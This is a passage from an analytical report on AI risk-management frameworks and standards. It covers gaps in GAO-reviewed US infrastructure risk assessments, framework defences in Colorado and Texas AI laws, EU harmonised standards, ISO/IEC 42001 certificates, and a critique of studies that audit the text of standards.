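| Identify risks | Yes, but without likelihood | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | No | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify mitigations | Yes | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Link mitigations to risks | No | 0 | 7 | 10 |

To identify risks fully, an assessment had to include the threats, the vulnerabilities they could exploit, the likelihood and the impact. Most assessments included everything except likelihood. Only one included likelihood, and it must have omitted at least one of the others, because no assessment included all four.

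Assessments that included mitigations often didn't link them to specific risks. One listed mitigations for attacks that use AI but didn't connect them to the attacks it had described. Another mentioned several strategies for keeping networks reliable without naming any.

Omitting likelihood lowers two of the six scores. Without it, an assessment can't fully identify risks or evaluate the level of risk, which GAO defines as a combination of likelihood and impact. GAO also scored the evaluation of risk level strictly. Most assessments gave the impact, which is half of what that activity needs, but all 17 got "not at all" instead of "partially".

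An invented example shows why likelihood matters. A water company faces two risks from its AI systems:

| Risk | Loss if it happens | Chance per year | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker takes over the AI that controls water treatment | $50 million | 0.1% | $50,000 |
| The AI that monitors pipes misses a major leak | $2 million | 10% | $200,000 |

An assessment that gives only the impact makes the attack look 25 times as important as the leak. But leaks are so much more likely that they cost four times as much in an average year. The company might still deal with the attack first, because contaminated water could kill people, but it should know that dealing with leaks would save more on average. If the assessment also doesn't link mitigations to risks, the company could buy five safeguards without noticing that none of them helps with leaks.

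### Did the template cause the gaps?

Most agencies told GAO that they had followed the template and its companion guidance, and GAO calls the incomplete guidance a contributing factor. Agencies under criticism have a reason to blame the template, but CISA, which wrote it, also acknowledged that it needed improvement.

The results fit this explanation. The agencies fully addressed the three activities that the template covered properly in 48 of 51 cases (three activities in each of 17 assessments), but fully addressed the other three in none of 51. They had the same deadline for all six activities, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation.

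The 90-day deadline could still be part of the explanation, since people who are short of time do what the form asks and stop. The agencies told GAO that the deadline was a significant challenge. *CISA confers with critical infrastructure groups on AI risk assessments* (Mitchell, 2024) reported that CISA had already mentioned the "quick timelines" in January 2024, a month before the audit began, so the agencies weren't inventing an excuse for the auditors.

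Lack of data is a better alternative explanation for the missing likelihoods. Agencies had few records of AI failures in infrastructure, and listing uses of AI is much easier than estimating how often they will go wrong. If the template had included a column for likelihood, many agencies might have left it blank or guessed.

Linking mitigations to risks is a better test of the template's effect because it needs no failure statistics. Nearly every assessment already contained some risks and some mitigations, so the agencies only had to match them. Ten assessments made no links. GAO's summary says this happened "because the level of risk was not evaluated", while the body of the report calls that only a contributing factor. The body is more convincing, because an engineer can write that a manual valve protects against a faulty AI controller without knowing how often the controller fails.

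Of 18 industry councils, 17 told GAO that the agencies had asked for their views on AI risks in their sectors, so poor consultation probably didn't cause the omissions.

The 17 assessments are also less independent than they look, because CISA led nine of them. GAO didn't publish which sector had which result, since the assessments may contain sensitive information. But its totals for each sector are enough to separate CISA's nine from the rest:

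| Result | CISA's nine | Other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Fully described the method | 9 | 6 |
| Fully identified uses of AI | 9 | 8 |
| Fully identified mitigations | 9 | 7 |
| Evaluated the level of risk | 0 | 0 |
| Made some links between mitigations and risks | 4 | 3 |

CISA's nine assessments are weak evidence that the template misled anybody, because CISA may have left likelihood out of both the template and its own assessments for the same reason, such as a lack of data. The other eight are more informative, although other parts of DHS helped lead two of them. They have the same gaps, as one would expect if the template had shaped them, but their authors also had the same deadline and the same shortage of data.

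Fully separating these causes would require a comparison group that worked without the template. GAO said that "most" agencies followed it, but reported no separate results for any that did not. I think the template probably explains much of the failure to link mitigations to risks, and a smaller part of the failure to estimate likelihood.

The second round of assessments, due in January 2025, could have been a better test. CISA had by then revised the template to include links for mitigations, but it still didn't fully cover likelihood. If the template caused the omissions, the links should have improved more than the coverage of likelihood. I know of no published results from that round. President Trump rescinded the order requiring the assessments in January 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *Policy Shift in AI Oversight Sparks Debate on Innovation and Regulation* (2025).

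### Why GAO noticed

Agencies wrote the 17 risk assessments about the sectors they oversee. GAO reviewed them and caught the omissions because it didn't use the DHS template as its checklist. It gave the agencies 48 out of 102, or 47%, across all six activities. An auditor who checked only the three activities that the template covered properly would have given them 48 out of 51, or 94%.

A commercial auditor who builds a checklist from the client's framework would inflate the score in the same way, so even an independent reviewer needs criteria developed separately from that framework.

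The DHS template left out likelihood, which should be assessed for every risk, so its omission was broader than the missing items in the earlier detection model. One of the 17 assessments addressed likelihood anyway, so assessors sometimes supply what a template lacks. All 17 used the same template and had a very short deadline, so I wouldn't use that rate to predict what auditors elsewhere would do.

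GAO's low scores also reflect what DHS requested as much as how carefully the agencies worked. GAO began its audit after the agencies had submitted their assessments, so the agencies couldn't have known which six activities it would score. Dave Hinchman, who led the review, said in the GAO podcast *Artificial Intelligence Could Improve Critical Infrastructure Services, But It Comes with Risks* (2024) that the DHS guidance "didn't require those six risk assessment characteristics". The DHS template did, however, have sections for three of the six and for part of a fourth.

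### The unfinished repair

DHS used the incomplete assessments before anyone had corrected them. CISA analysed all 17 together, and DHS drew on that analysis for the safety guidelines it published for infrastructure companies in April 2024. The assessments listed more than 150 beneficial uses of AI but contained almost no information about how likely the risks were.

In August 2024, CISA issued a revised template that defined threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, encouraged percentages or rankings, and linked mitigations to particular uses of AI. GAO counted the links as an improvement, but a link to a use doesn't specify which of that use's risks the mitigation addresses. For example, an AI system that controls a dam's gates could misread a sensor or be vulnerable to hackers. A backup sensor would help only with the first problem, but a table organised by use would list it beside both.

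The revised template still didn't fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. In November 2024 DHS published another framework, which sets out who is responsible for what when infrastructure uses AI. CISA officials told GAO that this framework also covered impact but not likelihood.

GAO recommended that DHS quickly fix the remaining gaps in its guidance and share the improved version with all nine agencies. GAO specified all nine because CISA was planning a workshop for its own sectors and hadn't said whether the other agencies would get the new guidance. DHS agreed in a letter dated 2 December 2024 and promised guidance with scores for likelihood and consequences by 31 March 2025, two months after the second round of assessments was due.

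The repair was not made by that date. In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which gives states and local governments more responsibility for preparedness. It also requires a review of federal infrastructure policies, including National Security Memorandum 22. CISA's guidance on sector risk assessments helps agencies meet the memorandum's requirements, according to the agency's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* page. DHS has therefore told GAO that nobody can develop new sector assessments until the review ends.

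The review is late. The order set a deadline of 15 September 2025, according to JD Supra's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the policy documents meant to put the order into effect were still unavailable in March 2026. In July 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027, exactly two years after the original date. I know of no change since then.

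CISA may also have less capacity to do the work. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October, in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, that the agency was rebuilding after staffing cuts and would spend a year reviewing its capabilities.

Agencies aren't filling in the template because of the pause, but the pause is a weaker reason not to correct it. DHS could add questions about likelihood now, although waiting might make sense if the review will change who does the assessments. Those questions may also have become harder to answer. According to the Congressional Research Service, in March 2025 DHS ended arrangements that had let companies and agencies discuss infrastructure risks in confidence. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, so they probably hold many of the incident records needed to estimate likelihood.

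If states take over the assessments, they will need their own templates. A template based on the 2023 version would repeat all its omissions, and one based on the August 2024 version would still not fully address likelihood.

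## Laws and certificates that rely on a framework

CISA only offered its template for consideration, but most agencies followed it. Companies have more reason to follow a voluntary framework when doing so gives them a defence in court, when authorities presume that a system that follows it is lawful, or when customers want a certificate before they buy. NIST's framework is voluntary, but according to Dhiman, US agencies and purchasers increasingly expect companies to follow it.

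A gap in a framework can be more harmful when legal protection depends on that framework. A company that uses NIST's list as a starting point has good reason to add to it. But if the company's legal protection depends only on the list, adding categories costs money without adding protection.

### Colorado's original AI Act

In 2024 Colorado passed an AI Act to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. The text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024), relied on NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 in two places:

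- A company using a high-risk system needed a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 "or" another recognised framework. The company's size, the system's uses and the sensitivity of the data also counted.
- A company that broke the law had a defence if it found and fixed the violation through user feedback, red-teaming or internal review, and otherwise complied with NIST's framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001. It could also rely on another recognised framework or one that the attorney general had designated.

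A company that followed only NIST's framework could therefore have had an acceptable programme but, on the most natural reading, no defence. The legislature may have wanted a stricter test for the defence. Still, a consultant who copied the wrong list into a checklist would have wrongly reassured clients.

The word "compliance" also fits ISO/IEC 42001 better than NIST's framework, because the ISO standard contains requirements and a company can show a certificate for it. NIST's framework describes outcomes, and nobody certifies companies against it. A company relying on it would have had to argue from its own records that it complied, and the Act put the burden of proof on the company.

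NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both counted for the defence, but any other framework counted only if its standards were at least substantially equivalent to the Act's requirements. I think it was a mistake to exempt those two from the test, because neither is mainly about discrimination and both can change.

No court ever ruled on the defence. Colorado's 2024 Act will never take effect, because Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

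The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mentions neither NIST nor ISO. Developers must tell customers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Companies that use the system must notify people, explain an adverse decision within 30 days, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. Complying with the new law is not a defence under any other law.

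A defect in NIST's framework therefore does not directly affect Colorado's new law. But any compliance guide from 2024 or 2025 that lists a framework defence in Colorado is now out of date, and a checklist based on it would repeat the error.

### What Texas provides

Texas still has a framework defence. Its law, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, it bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm or crime.

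A defendant isn't liable if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. Feedback and testing count whatever framework the defendant uses, but an internal review counts only if the defendant "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

Suppose a manager at a software company secretly lowers the scores of job applicants over 50. If an internal review discovers this, the company can use the defence, provided it substantially complies with the Profile. If the attorney general discovers it first, complying with the Profile doesn't help.

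A gap in the framework can therefore hurt a company that relies on it. If the company's review uses a checklist that omits the problem, the company may never discover the violation and so never qualify for the defence. This gives companies a reason to look beyond the framework, which they would not have if compliance alone were a defence.

The Texas defence differs from Colorado's in other ways. It doesn't require the company to have fixed the violation. It sets no test of equivalence for other frameworks, so a weak but well-known one might be enough. It also names a profile for generative AI, although the law covers all AI systems. If the software that scores applicants doesn't generate content, much of the Profile has little to do with it.

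The defence may not matter much in practice. The attorney general has to give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and can't sue if the company fixes the violation in that time and documents the repair. So the defence is most useful for violations that a company can't or won't fix. If a court considers a violation impossible to fix, the penalty is $80,000 to $200,000.

### Fixed and changing references

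Like a standard that refers to another standard, a law can cite a fixed edition of a framework or the current one. Colorado's original Act cited the "latest version" of NIST's framework, and Texas cites the "most recent version" of the Profile. In this comparison, the changes by NIST are hypothetical:

| What NIST does | If the law cites the 2024 edition | If the law cites the current edition |
|---|---|---|
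| Adds a category for AI agents | Companies can ignore it | Companies have to follow it |
| Deletes the category for misinformation | Companies still need to cover it | Companies can drop it |
| Corrects a wrong tag | The mistake keeps its legal effect | The correction applies at once |

Citing a fixed edition gives companies certainty, but correcting a defect in that edition takes a new law, and the Texas Legislature normally meets only every other year.

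When a law refers to the current version of a framework, an outside body can change the law's effect without a vote by revising the framework. The White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. If Colorado's original Act had taken effect, its defence would have followed the revised framework automatically. To use that defence, companies accused of discrimination would have had to comply with a text that contained less about the subject.

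The Texas law also doesn't specify which date determines the most recent version. Suppose a company deploys a system in January, NIST publishes a new Profile in March, and an internal review discovers a violation in April. The company may have had only a month to read and adopt the new Profile. A grace period for adopting new versions would solve this.

Even a change to the Profile's title could cause a dispute. Federal agencies now have to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Texas law cites the Profile by its full old title. A court would probably accept a renamed Profile as the most recent version, but the company would have to argue that it is.

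I would prefer a law to cite a dated edition of a framework and require an official to review each new edition before it takes legal effect. The review would take time and money, but somebody would at least read the changes first. The EU does something close to this.

### How a European standard gains legal force

For the AI Act, a harmonised standard goes through these steps:

1. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for particular requirements of the Act.
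2. Experts on their joint committee, JTC 21, draft a text.
3. In a stage called the enquiry, national standards bodies vote on the draft and send comments.
4. The national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote on the revised text. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard.
5. The Commission assesses whether the standard accurately reflects the Act.
6. If the assessment is positive, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
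7. Authorities then presume that a high-risk system that conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's assessment is meant to examine a standard's substance. For many EU product laws, outside experts called HAS consultants also assess drafts for the Commission, so the drafters can correct problems before publication.

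The presumption has limits. The Commission can cite only part of a standard, and an authority can still prove that a particular system breaks the law.

If somebody finds a defect after the citation, the remedy is a formal objection under the EU's general regulation on standardisation. A member state or the European Parliament can tell the Commission that the standard doesn't fully meet the requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, and the presumption of conformity stands until it acts. Companies and consumer groups can't file a formal objection, so they have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do it.

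In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a measure that could let known defects into published AI standards. If the enquiry is positive, they can publish without a formal vote, and comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and JTC 21 is supposed to start on the next version immediately after publication.

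Suppose a national body votes yes but comments that a draft has no procedure for recording failed tests. Under the shortcut, the standard is published without one, and the comment is kept for the next version. Companies that conform to the published version may get the presumption in the meantime, unless the Commission notices the gap and refuses to cite the standard or the affected part.

### Where the AI Act standards are now

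One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed all the steps. It sets requirements for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first published standard in support of the Act. The draft standard on risk management, whose definition of risk was discussed earlier, is well behind.

| Step | EN 18286, quality management | prEN 18228, risk management |
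|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | An early draft failed to win enough votes and drew 1,288 comments | Began in May 2026 |
| Adoption by CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 | Not yet |
| Citation in the Official Journal | October 2026 | Not yet |
| Presumption of conformity | Since 14 October 2026 | None |

Digital Policy Alert gives the dates for EN 18286. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Golpayegani and colleagues cite a web page they visited on 22 October, but their paper still says that no harmonised standards for the Act have appeared. They are right that the full set is late.

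The early draft of EN 18286 failed its vote, so it didn't qualify for the shortcut. If the risk management draft passes its enquiry and the same rule applies, JTC 21 could publish it before dealing with the comments.

Providers should also read the European Commission's decision on EN 18286, the quality management standard, before assuming which duties its presumption of conformity covers. The Commission's request to the standards bodies describes a presumption for Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which deal with subjects such as risk management, data and human oversight, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. A good quality management system doesn't show that a hiring tool's training data is adequate.

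The Commission's decision to cite EN 18286 implies that it found the text compatible with the Act, but the text may still have defects. Outsiders would learn more from seeing how the drafters answered the 1,288 comments. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked for more openness about how standards bodies develop these standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

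The clearest published criticism is the Joint Research Centre's earlier warning that international standards tend to protect organisations rather than individuals. JTC 21 then wrote a definition of risk closer to the Act's, so an early assessment can lead to a defect being corrected before it has legal effect.

In June the European Parliament and Council (2026) approved the amendment that postponed most high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. When a law depends on standards, late standards can therefore delay the protections it was meant to provide.

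The postponement does help quality by giving companies time to try EN 18286 on real systems and report problems before anyone needs its presumption of conformity. The standard's citation comes more than 13 months before December 2027, when providers of stand-alone high-risk systems must start to comply.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an accredited body found that an organisation's system for managing AI met the standard. The auditor reviews areas such as policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and how the organisation corrects mistakes, but doesn't certify that a particular model is accurate, fair or safe.

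The certificate may also cover only part of a company, such as one product team in one country. The company can leave out some of the standard's controls if it justifies the choice in a document called the statement of applicability. A customer who wants to know what a certificate covers should ask for both its stated scope and that document.

Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to Dhiman. A company that releases a new version of its model every month could release 11 or 12 between audits. The auditor may never have seen the version a customer uses, so the customer is relying on the company's own process to test it. This isn't a flaw in the standard if that process tests every version properly.

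In this invented case, everyone follows the rules. A travel company uses an AI agent to rebook cancelled flights. Its risk assessment covers privacy, bias and wrong answers, but not wrong actions. The certifier confirms that the company assessed those three risks, gave each an owner and reviewed them every year, and issues a certificate. The agent then misreads an instruction and cancels 300 valid bookings.

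The certificate was valid, and nobody had falsified the records. ISO/IEC 42001 has no specific item on AI agents, and the company didn't add one. The standard does require companies to assess their own risks, so an auditor could have asked what the agent was able to cancel, but she would have had to think of the question herself.

Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds AI-specific rules, including rules on auditors' competence, to the general requirements for bodies that certify management systems. In terms of the earlier detection model, these rules should make auditors better at understanding and checking the items on the list. They don't add missing items, although a more knowledgeable auditor is more likely to notice that one is missing.

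A certificate can still be worth paying for, because the audit should reveal whether a company has an inventory of its AI systems and someone responsible for them. A company with neither is unlikely to manage any risk well. It is a mistake, however, to use the certificate as evidence of how a system behaves, which the standard wasn't written to provide.

### Fraud and inherited error

A misleading certificate or compliance report can result from lying or from an honest use of a defective document, and the remedies differ.

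The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. The company hid the silicone from the auditors, and a French court convicted its founder of fraud in 2013. A better-written quality standard wouldn't have prevented the fraud, because the company was lying about what it did. Surprise visits and tests of the implants themselves would have had a better chance of exposing it.

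In the 17 US infrastructure assessments, by contrast, officials could leave out likelihood without lying because the form they filled in was incomplete. Surprise visits would not have found any dishonesty.

Reused text can be a sign of either problem or neither. Suppose a consultant sells the same documents to two companies with different chatbots. Identical policies on who approves a new system may be fine for both. If both reports also show that exactly 7 of 412 test prompts leaked personal data, somebody should ask for the test logs, because different systems rarely give identical results.

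Even if the logs are real and the results differ, the reports can still share an error. The consultant's template might include a test for whether a chatbot leaks data from its prompt, but none for whether it repeats personal data from its training material. Both companies' reports would then omit the second risk. Checking signatures, dates and logs wouldn't reveal the omission, so the reviewer also has to compare the template with an outside list of risks.

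When a gap comes from the template, calling it fraud unfairly blames the people who filled in the form and draws attention away from the template, which other companies may still be using. Treating fraud as a documentation problem is worse, because a company willing to invent test results can also invent them for a better template.

### Does legal reliance improve standards?

A good argument for having laws rely on standards is that this improves the standards. People read a document more carefully when it can cost them money. Companies pay experts to attend standards meetings, consumer groups have a reason to take part, and officials have to check the text before they give it legal force.

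EN 18286 offers some support for this. The failed vote on its early draft shows that the process can reject a text. The European consumer organisation ANEC took part from the start and pushed for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Few voluntary frameworks get that much attention. But this is one case, and the number of comments and ANEC's participation don't show how many defects the drafters removed.

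Reliance also creates pressure to hurry. CEN and CENELEC introduced their shortcut because the Act needed the standards soon, but it postpones corrections. Companies that have paid to conform to an edition have a reason to resist changes to it, even good ones. Large companies can also afford to send experts to years of meetings more easily than charities can, so more money doesn't guarantee a better balance of views.

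I find the argument convincing for the EU, where the Commission requests the standards, reviews them and can refuse to cite them. It is much weaker for Texas, which gives legal effect to a federal document but doesn't pay for its revision and has no procedure in its law for reviewing a new version. If NIST stopped updating the Profile, the most recent version would still be the 2024 edition, which has the wrong tags on its test for leaks of personal information.

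## Reading standards line by line to find defects

Close reading of a standard can uncover many defects before a law, a certificate or a checklist depends on it. The best-documented method comes from digital security, where *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) audited the text of three US standards rather than the organisations that follow them.

### Assume perfect compliance

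The three standards protect federal tax data (IRS Publication 1075), credit card data (PCI DSS) and power grid control systems (NERC CIP 007-6). In a workshop talk, Stevens and colleagues said their guiding question was, "Even if you had perfect compliance, what else could go wrong?"

For example, the tax standard describes how to restore a system from backups after an attack, but doesn't require technicians to check the backups first. A technician who follows every line could reinstall a copy the attacker had already infected. An ordinary audit would find nothing wrong, because the technician complied with the standard.

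The method has five steps:

1. Several researchers read every line separately. Each logs the exact phrase, its section and what could go wrong.
2. They read one another's entries and mark whether they had found the same problem and whether they agree that it is one.
3. They drop any entry without unanimous agreement.
4. They sort the remaining issues by root cause, rate the probability and severity of each, and look up the resulting risk level in a table.
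5. People who work with the standard judge a sample of the issues. They confirm an issue if they have seen it in practice, call it plausible if they haven't but think it could happen, or reject it.

Six researchers read the tax standard, four the grid standard and three the card standard. They found 148 issues.

| Standard | Controls | Issues | Issues per 100 controls | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
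|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data | 309 | 81 | 26 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Credit cards | 851 | 46 | 5 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Power grid | 79 | 21 | 27 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Stevens and colleagues call the grid standard the strongest of the three. It has the fewest issues, but it is also by far the shortest, and it has at least as many issues for its length as the tax standard.

The experts confirmed 36 of the 49 issues they saw, or 73%. That rate doesn't apply to all 148 issues, because the researchers deliberately showed the experts the most serious ones. The rate also differed greatly between standards. The grid expert, who had helped write many of the grid standards, confirmed only one of nine issues. He rated the issues as less likely than the researchers did because other documents in the same series cover some of the danger.

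Some defects come from grammar. The tax standard requires a review of access policies after any "significant change", but the requirement is in the passive voice and doesn't name a reviewer. A recruiter with no security training could therefore do the review and decide that no change was significant. Other defects favor companies that do less. The card standard had extra checks for companies that monitor their wireless networks automatically, so a company without such monitoring had fewer ways to fail.

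NIST told the researchers that nobody meant compliance programmes as audit checklists, but all four experts had seen auditors use them that way, line by line.

### How the standards bodies responded

Stevens and colleagues found no established way to report a defect in a standard, so they contacted everyone they could think of.

| Organisation | Response |
|---|---|
| Payment card council | Changed one section in its draft of version 4 and considered changes to the ambiguous wording |
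| Internal Revenue Service | Sent only automated replies to nine attempts over three months |
| Grid standards (through the expert) | Promised to raise the issues in future working groups, with a new edition years away |
| NIST's cybersecurity centre | Offered to use the findings in future revisions |
| US-CERT, MITRE and NIST's vulnerability database | Replied that flaws in compliance documents were outside their remit |
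| Department of Homeland Security | Its external affairs office told interested staff to stop communicating |

The card standard changed substantially. The old text required security only in the part of a network that held card data, so a company could pass with no security anywhere else. An attacker could break into the unprotected part and move from there to the card data.

US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, gives reference numbers to software flaws that need a patch. The researchers argued that rewriting a bad sentence in a standard is also a patch, but US-CERT insisted that a patch must apply to a specific piece of software. Without a central list of defects in standards, people writing the next standard can't look up the mistakes in the last one.

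About half of the tax standard's issues (49%) are in a section that the IRS copied from old versions of NIST's catalogue of security controls, which NIST had since updated twice. The section still required users to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write passwords down near their desks.

### The same method on three AI frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU's ALTAI questionnaire, and the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator. Five researchers read the documents independently between May 2023 and May 2024 and logged 136 concerns.

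Four experts then checked a subset of the concerns, chosen partly at random but with priority for the most serious. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* doesn't give the size of the subset, but the experts probably saw a small part of the 136, because they took 65 minutes on average, while those in the 2020 study took 85 minutes to judge between 9 and 20 issues each. A concern needed support from three of the four. The paper describes all four as industry experts, but its table lists one as working only in academia.

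The researchers used the same four root causes as Stevens and colleagues:

| Root cause | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data vulnerability | The text could lead to a leak of sensitive data | The ICO toolkit suggests mapping where data flows but doesn't require it |
| Under-defined process | The text leaves out steps needed for security | NIST doesn't specify when a system "exceeds risk tolerances", so a dangerous one could stay in use |
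| Ambiguous specification | Readers could interpret the text differently | NIST doesn't define "acceptable limits" |
| Unenforceable control | Nobody can enforce the text as written | NIST asks for "regular tracking" without a frequency or method |

In each of the last three examples, NIST did not specify a limit or interval, but the researchers assigned them to three different causes. They put a fourth case, ALTAI's undefined "state-of-the-art" data protection, under data vulnerability. So the causes overlap, and another team could easily sort the same concerns differently.

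The experts corrected some of the researchers' mistakes. The researchers had called the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer unenforceable, but the experts pointed out that a company can document the consultation and an auditor can check the record. This concern still appears to be among the 30 that the paper counts for the toolkit.

### What an alpha of 0.84 means

To measure how well the five readers agreed, the study used Krippendorff's alpha. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance, but it works with any number of raters:

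α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Values of 1 and 0 mean the same as for kappa, and researchers commonly treat 0.8 or more as reliable. Madhavan and colleagues report 0.88 for NIST, 0.84 for the ICO toolkit and 0.90 for ALTAI.

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues prepared the data for *How to Hack Compliance* by making a table with a row for each control and a column for each researcher. They entered 1 if the researcher saw a security concern in the control and 0 if not.

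Suppose five researchers read 100 controls. All five see a concern in the same 20, only one sees a concern in another 14, and nobody sees any in the other 66. Five researchers form ten pairs, and four of those pairs disagree on each of the 14 disputed controls, so observed disagreement is 14 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.056. If each concern is recorded as a one and each absence of concern as a zero, there are 114 ones and 386 zeros, and two entries picked at random would differ about 35.3% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.056 / 0.353, or 0.84.

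That is as high as the figure for the ICO toolkit, but in 14 of the 34 controls with a concern, only one person noticed anything. Unless the others were persuaded afterwards, the unanimity rule would delete the concerns about all 14 controls, including any that were real.

Researchers should also fill in the table before comparing notes, because reading a colleague's note makes agreement more likely. Stevens and colleagues describe their alpha as measuring independent discovery. The 2025 paper doesn't specify when its researchers filled in the table, and its alphas cover only whether a concern exists. The researchers settled each concern's cause, probability and severity by discussion, so their initial agreement on those is unknown.

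### The risk score and the gap percentage

Each concern gets a risk score:

Risk score = probability (1 to 5) × severity (1 to 4)

Each concern's score is its likelihood rank multiplied by its severity rank, so a "likely" (4) and "critical" (3) concern scores 12 out of a possible 20. The average scores are 10.54 for NIST, 10.10 for the ICO toolkit and 9.21 for ALTAI. Multiplying the ranks gives an unlikely catastrophe (1 × 4) and a likely triviality (4 × 1) the same score, although the study's own risk table rates the first as medium and the second as low.

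The "Compliance-Security Gap Percentage" is the measure that people quote:

Gap = concerns rated high or extremely high / all concerns × 100

The abstract reports that NIST "fails to address 69.23 percent of identified risks", but the formula measures what percentage of their complaints about the text the researchers rated as serious. They would have needed a reference list of risks, as in the coverage studies described earlier, to measure what share of risks NIST addresses.

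The gap can also rise when a framework improves. If NIST fixed every less serious concern but none of the serious ones, its gap would rise from 69% to 100%.

The average root cause score depends only on the number of causes, because each cause's score is its share of the total risk and the shares add up to 1. ALTAI's concerns have three causes and those of the other two documents have four, so the averages are 1/3 and 1/4 whatever the documents contain. The paper reports these averages as 0.33 and 0.25 and treats ALTAI's higher figure as a sign of weakness in its processes.

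The "Attack Vector Potential Index" multiplies each cause's share of the risk by its share of the concerns and adds up the results. If every concern carries equal risk, ALTAI's index is (19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)², or 0.51, which matches the published figure. The same calculation gives the published 0.29 for NIST and 0.30 for the ICO toolkit. So the index mostly measures how concentrated the concerns are in one cause. A framework with a single trivial concern would score 1, the worst possible result, so ALTAI's highest score doesn't show that it is the most exposed to attack.

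### Checking the study against itself

One table in the paper gives ALTAI 78 concerns and NIST 28. The text and a later table reverse these figures, and they must be right, because the counts for each root cause add up to 78 in the NIST section and 28 in the ALTAI section. Similarly, the two papers by Stevens and colleagues disagree about which of the card and grid standards has an alpha of 0.797 and which has 0.801.

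The gap percentages are harder to explain. The text gives the number of concerns at each risk level, so readers can work out the gap themselves:

| Framework | All concerns | High or extremely high, from the text | Gap from those counts | Published gap | Serious concerns the published gap implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% | 54 |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% | 21 |
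| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% | 24 |

The published figures imply five, four and five extra serious concerns. This may be an arithmetic error, or it may result from the paper defining "high" risk in two ways, once in its risk table and once beside the gap formula. A concern that is "likely" and of "moderate" severity is medium risk in the table but high risk under the formula. If 14 of the medium concerns have that combination, split five, four and five, both sets of figures are correct under their own definitions. The paper links to a spreadsheet of all its findings, so counting those concerns would show whether the definitions explain the difference.

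Stevens and colleagues also assign two different risk levels to the same combination of likelihood and severity. They rate both the backup problem and the vague policy reviews as likely and moderately severe, but call the first high-risk and the second moderate-risk.

Even if this explains the difference, the ranking means little. The ICO toolkit has the largest gap either way, but its gap exceeds NIST's by almost 11 percentage points in the published figures and by only half a point with the counts in the text. Whether NIST or ALTAI has the smallest gap depends on how one combination of ratings is classified.

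The discussion section gives NIST's gap as 56.41%, or 44 concerns out of 78, which matches neither definition of "high". The same section gives ALTAI a root cause score of 8.50 and an attack index of 4.23, but under the paper's formulas neither can exceed 1. I suspect these numbers are left over from an earlier draft with different formulas. They are still in the latest version, from 26 July 2025, more than five months after the first.

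The headline figures have already spread. Cyber Science Lab's *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* page repeats the 69.23% and the 80%. In slides for a July 2025 workshop, Madhavan and colleagues say that 60–80% of high-risk AI vulnerabilities "remain unaddressed", although the original figures are percentages of complaints rather than of dangers.

The slides also claim that 55 AI security breaches in 2023 involved compliant systems. The paper describes the 55 as an increase in AI-related security breaches and doesn't mention compliance. The article the paper cites has a headline about 55 AI incidents of any kind. Greenberg calls this citation diversion, and here it happened in two steps.

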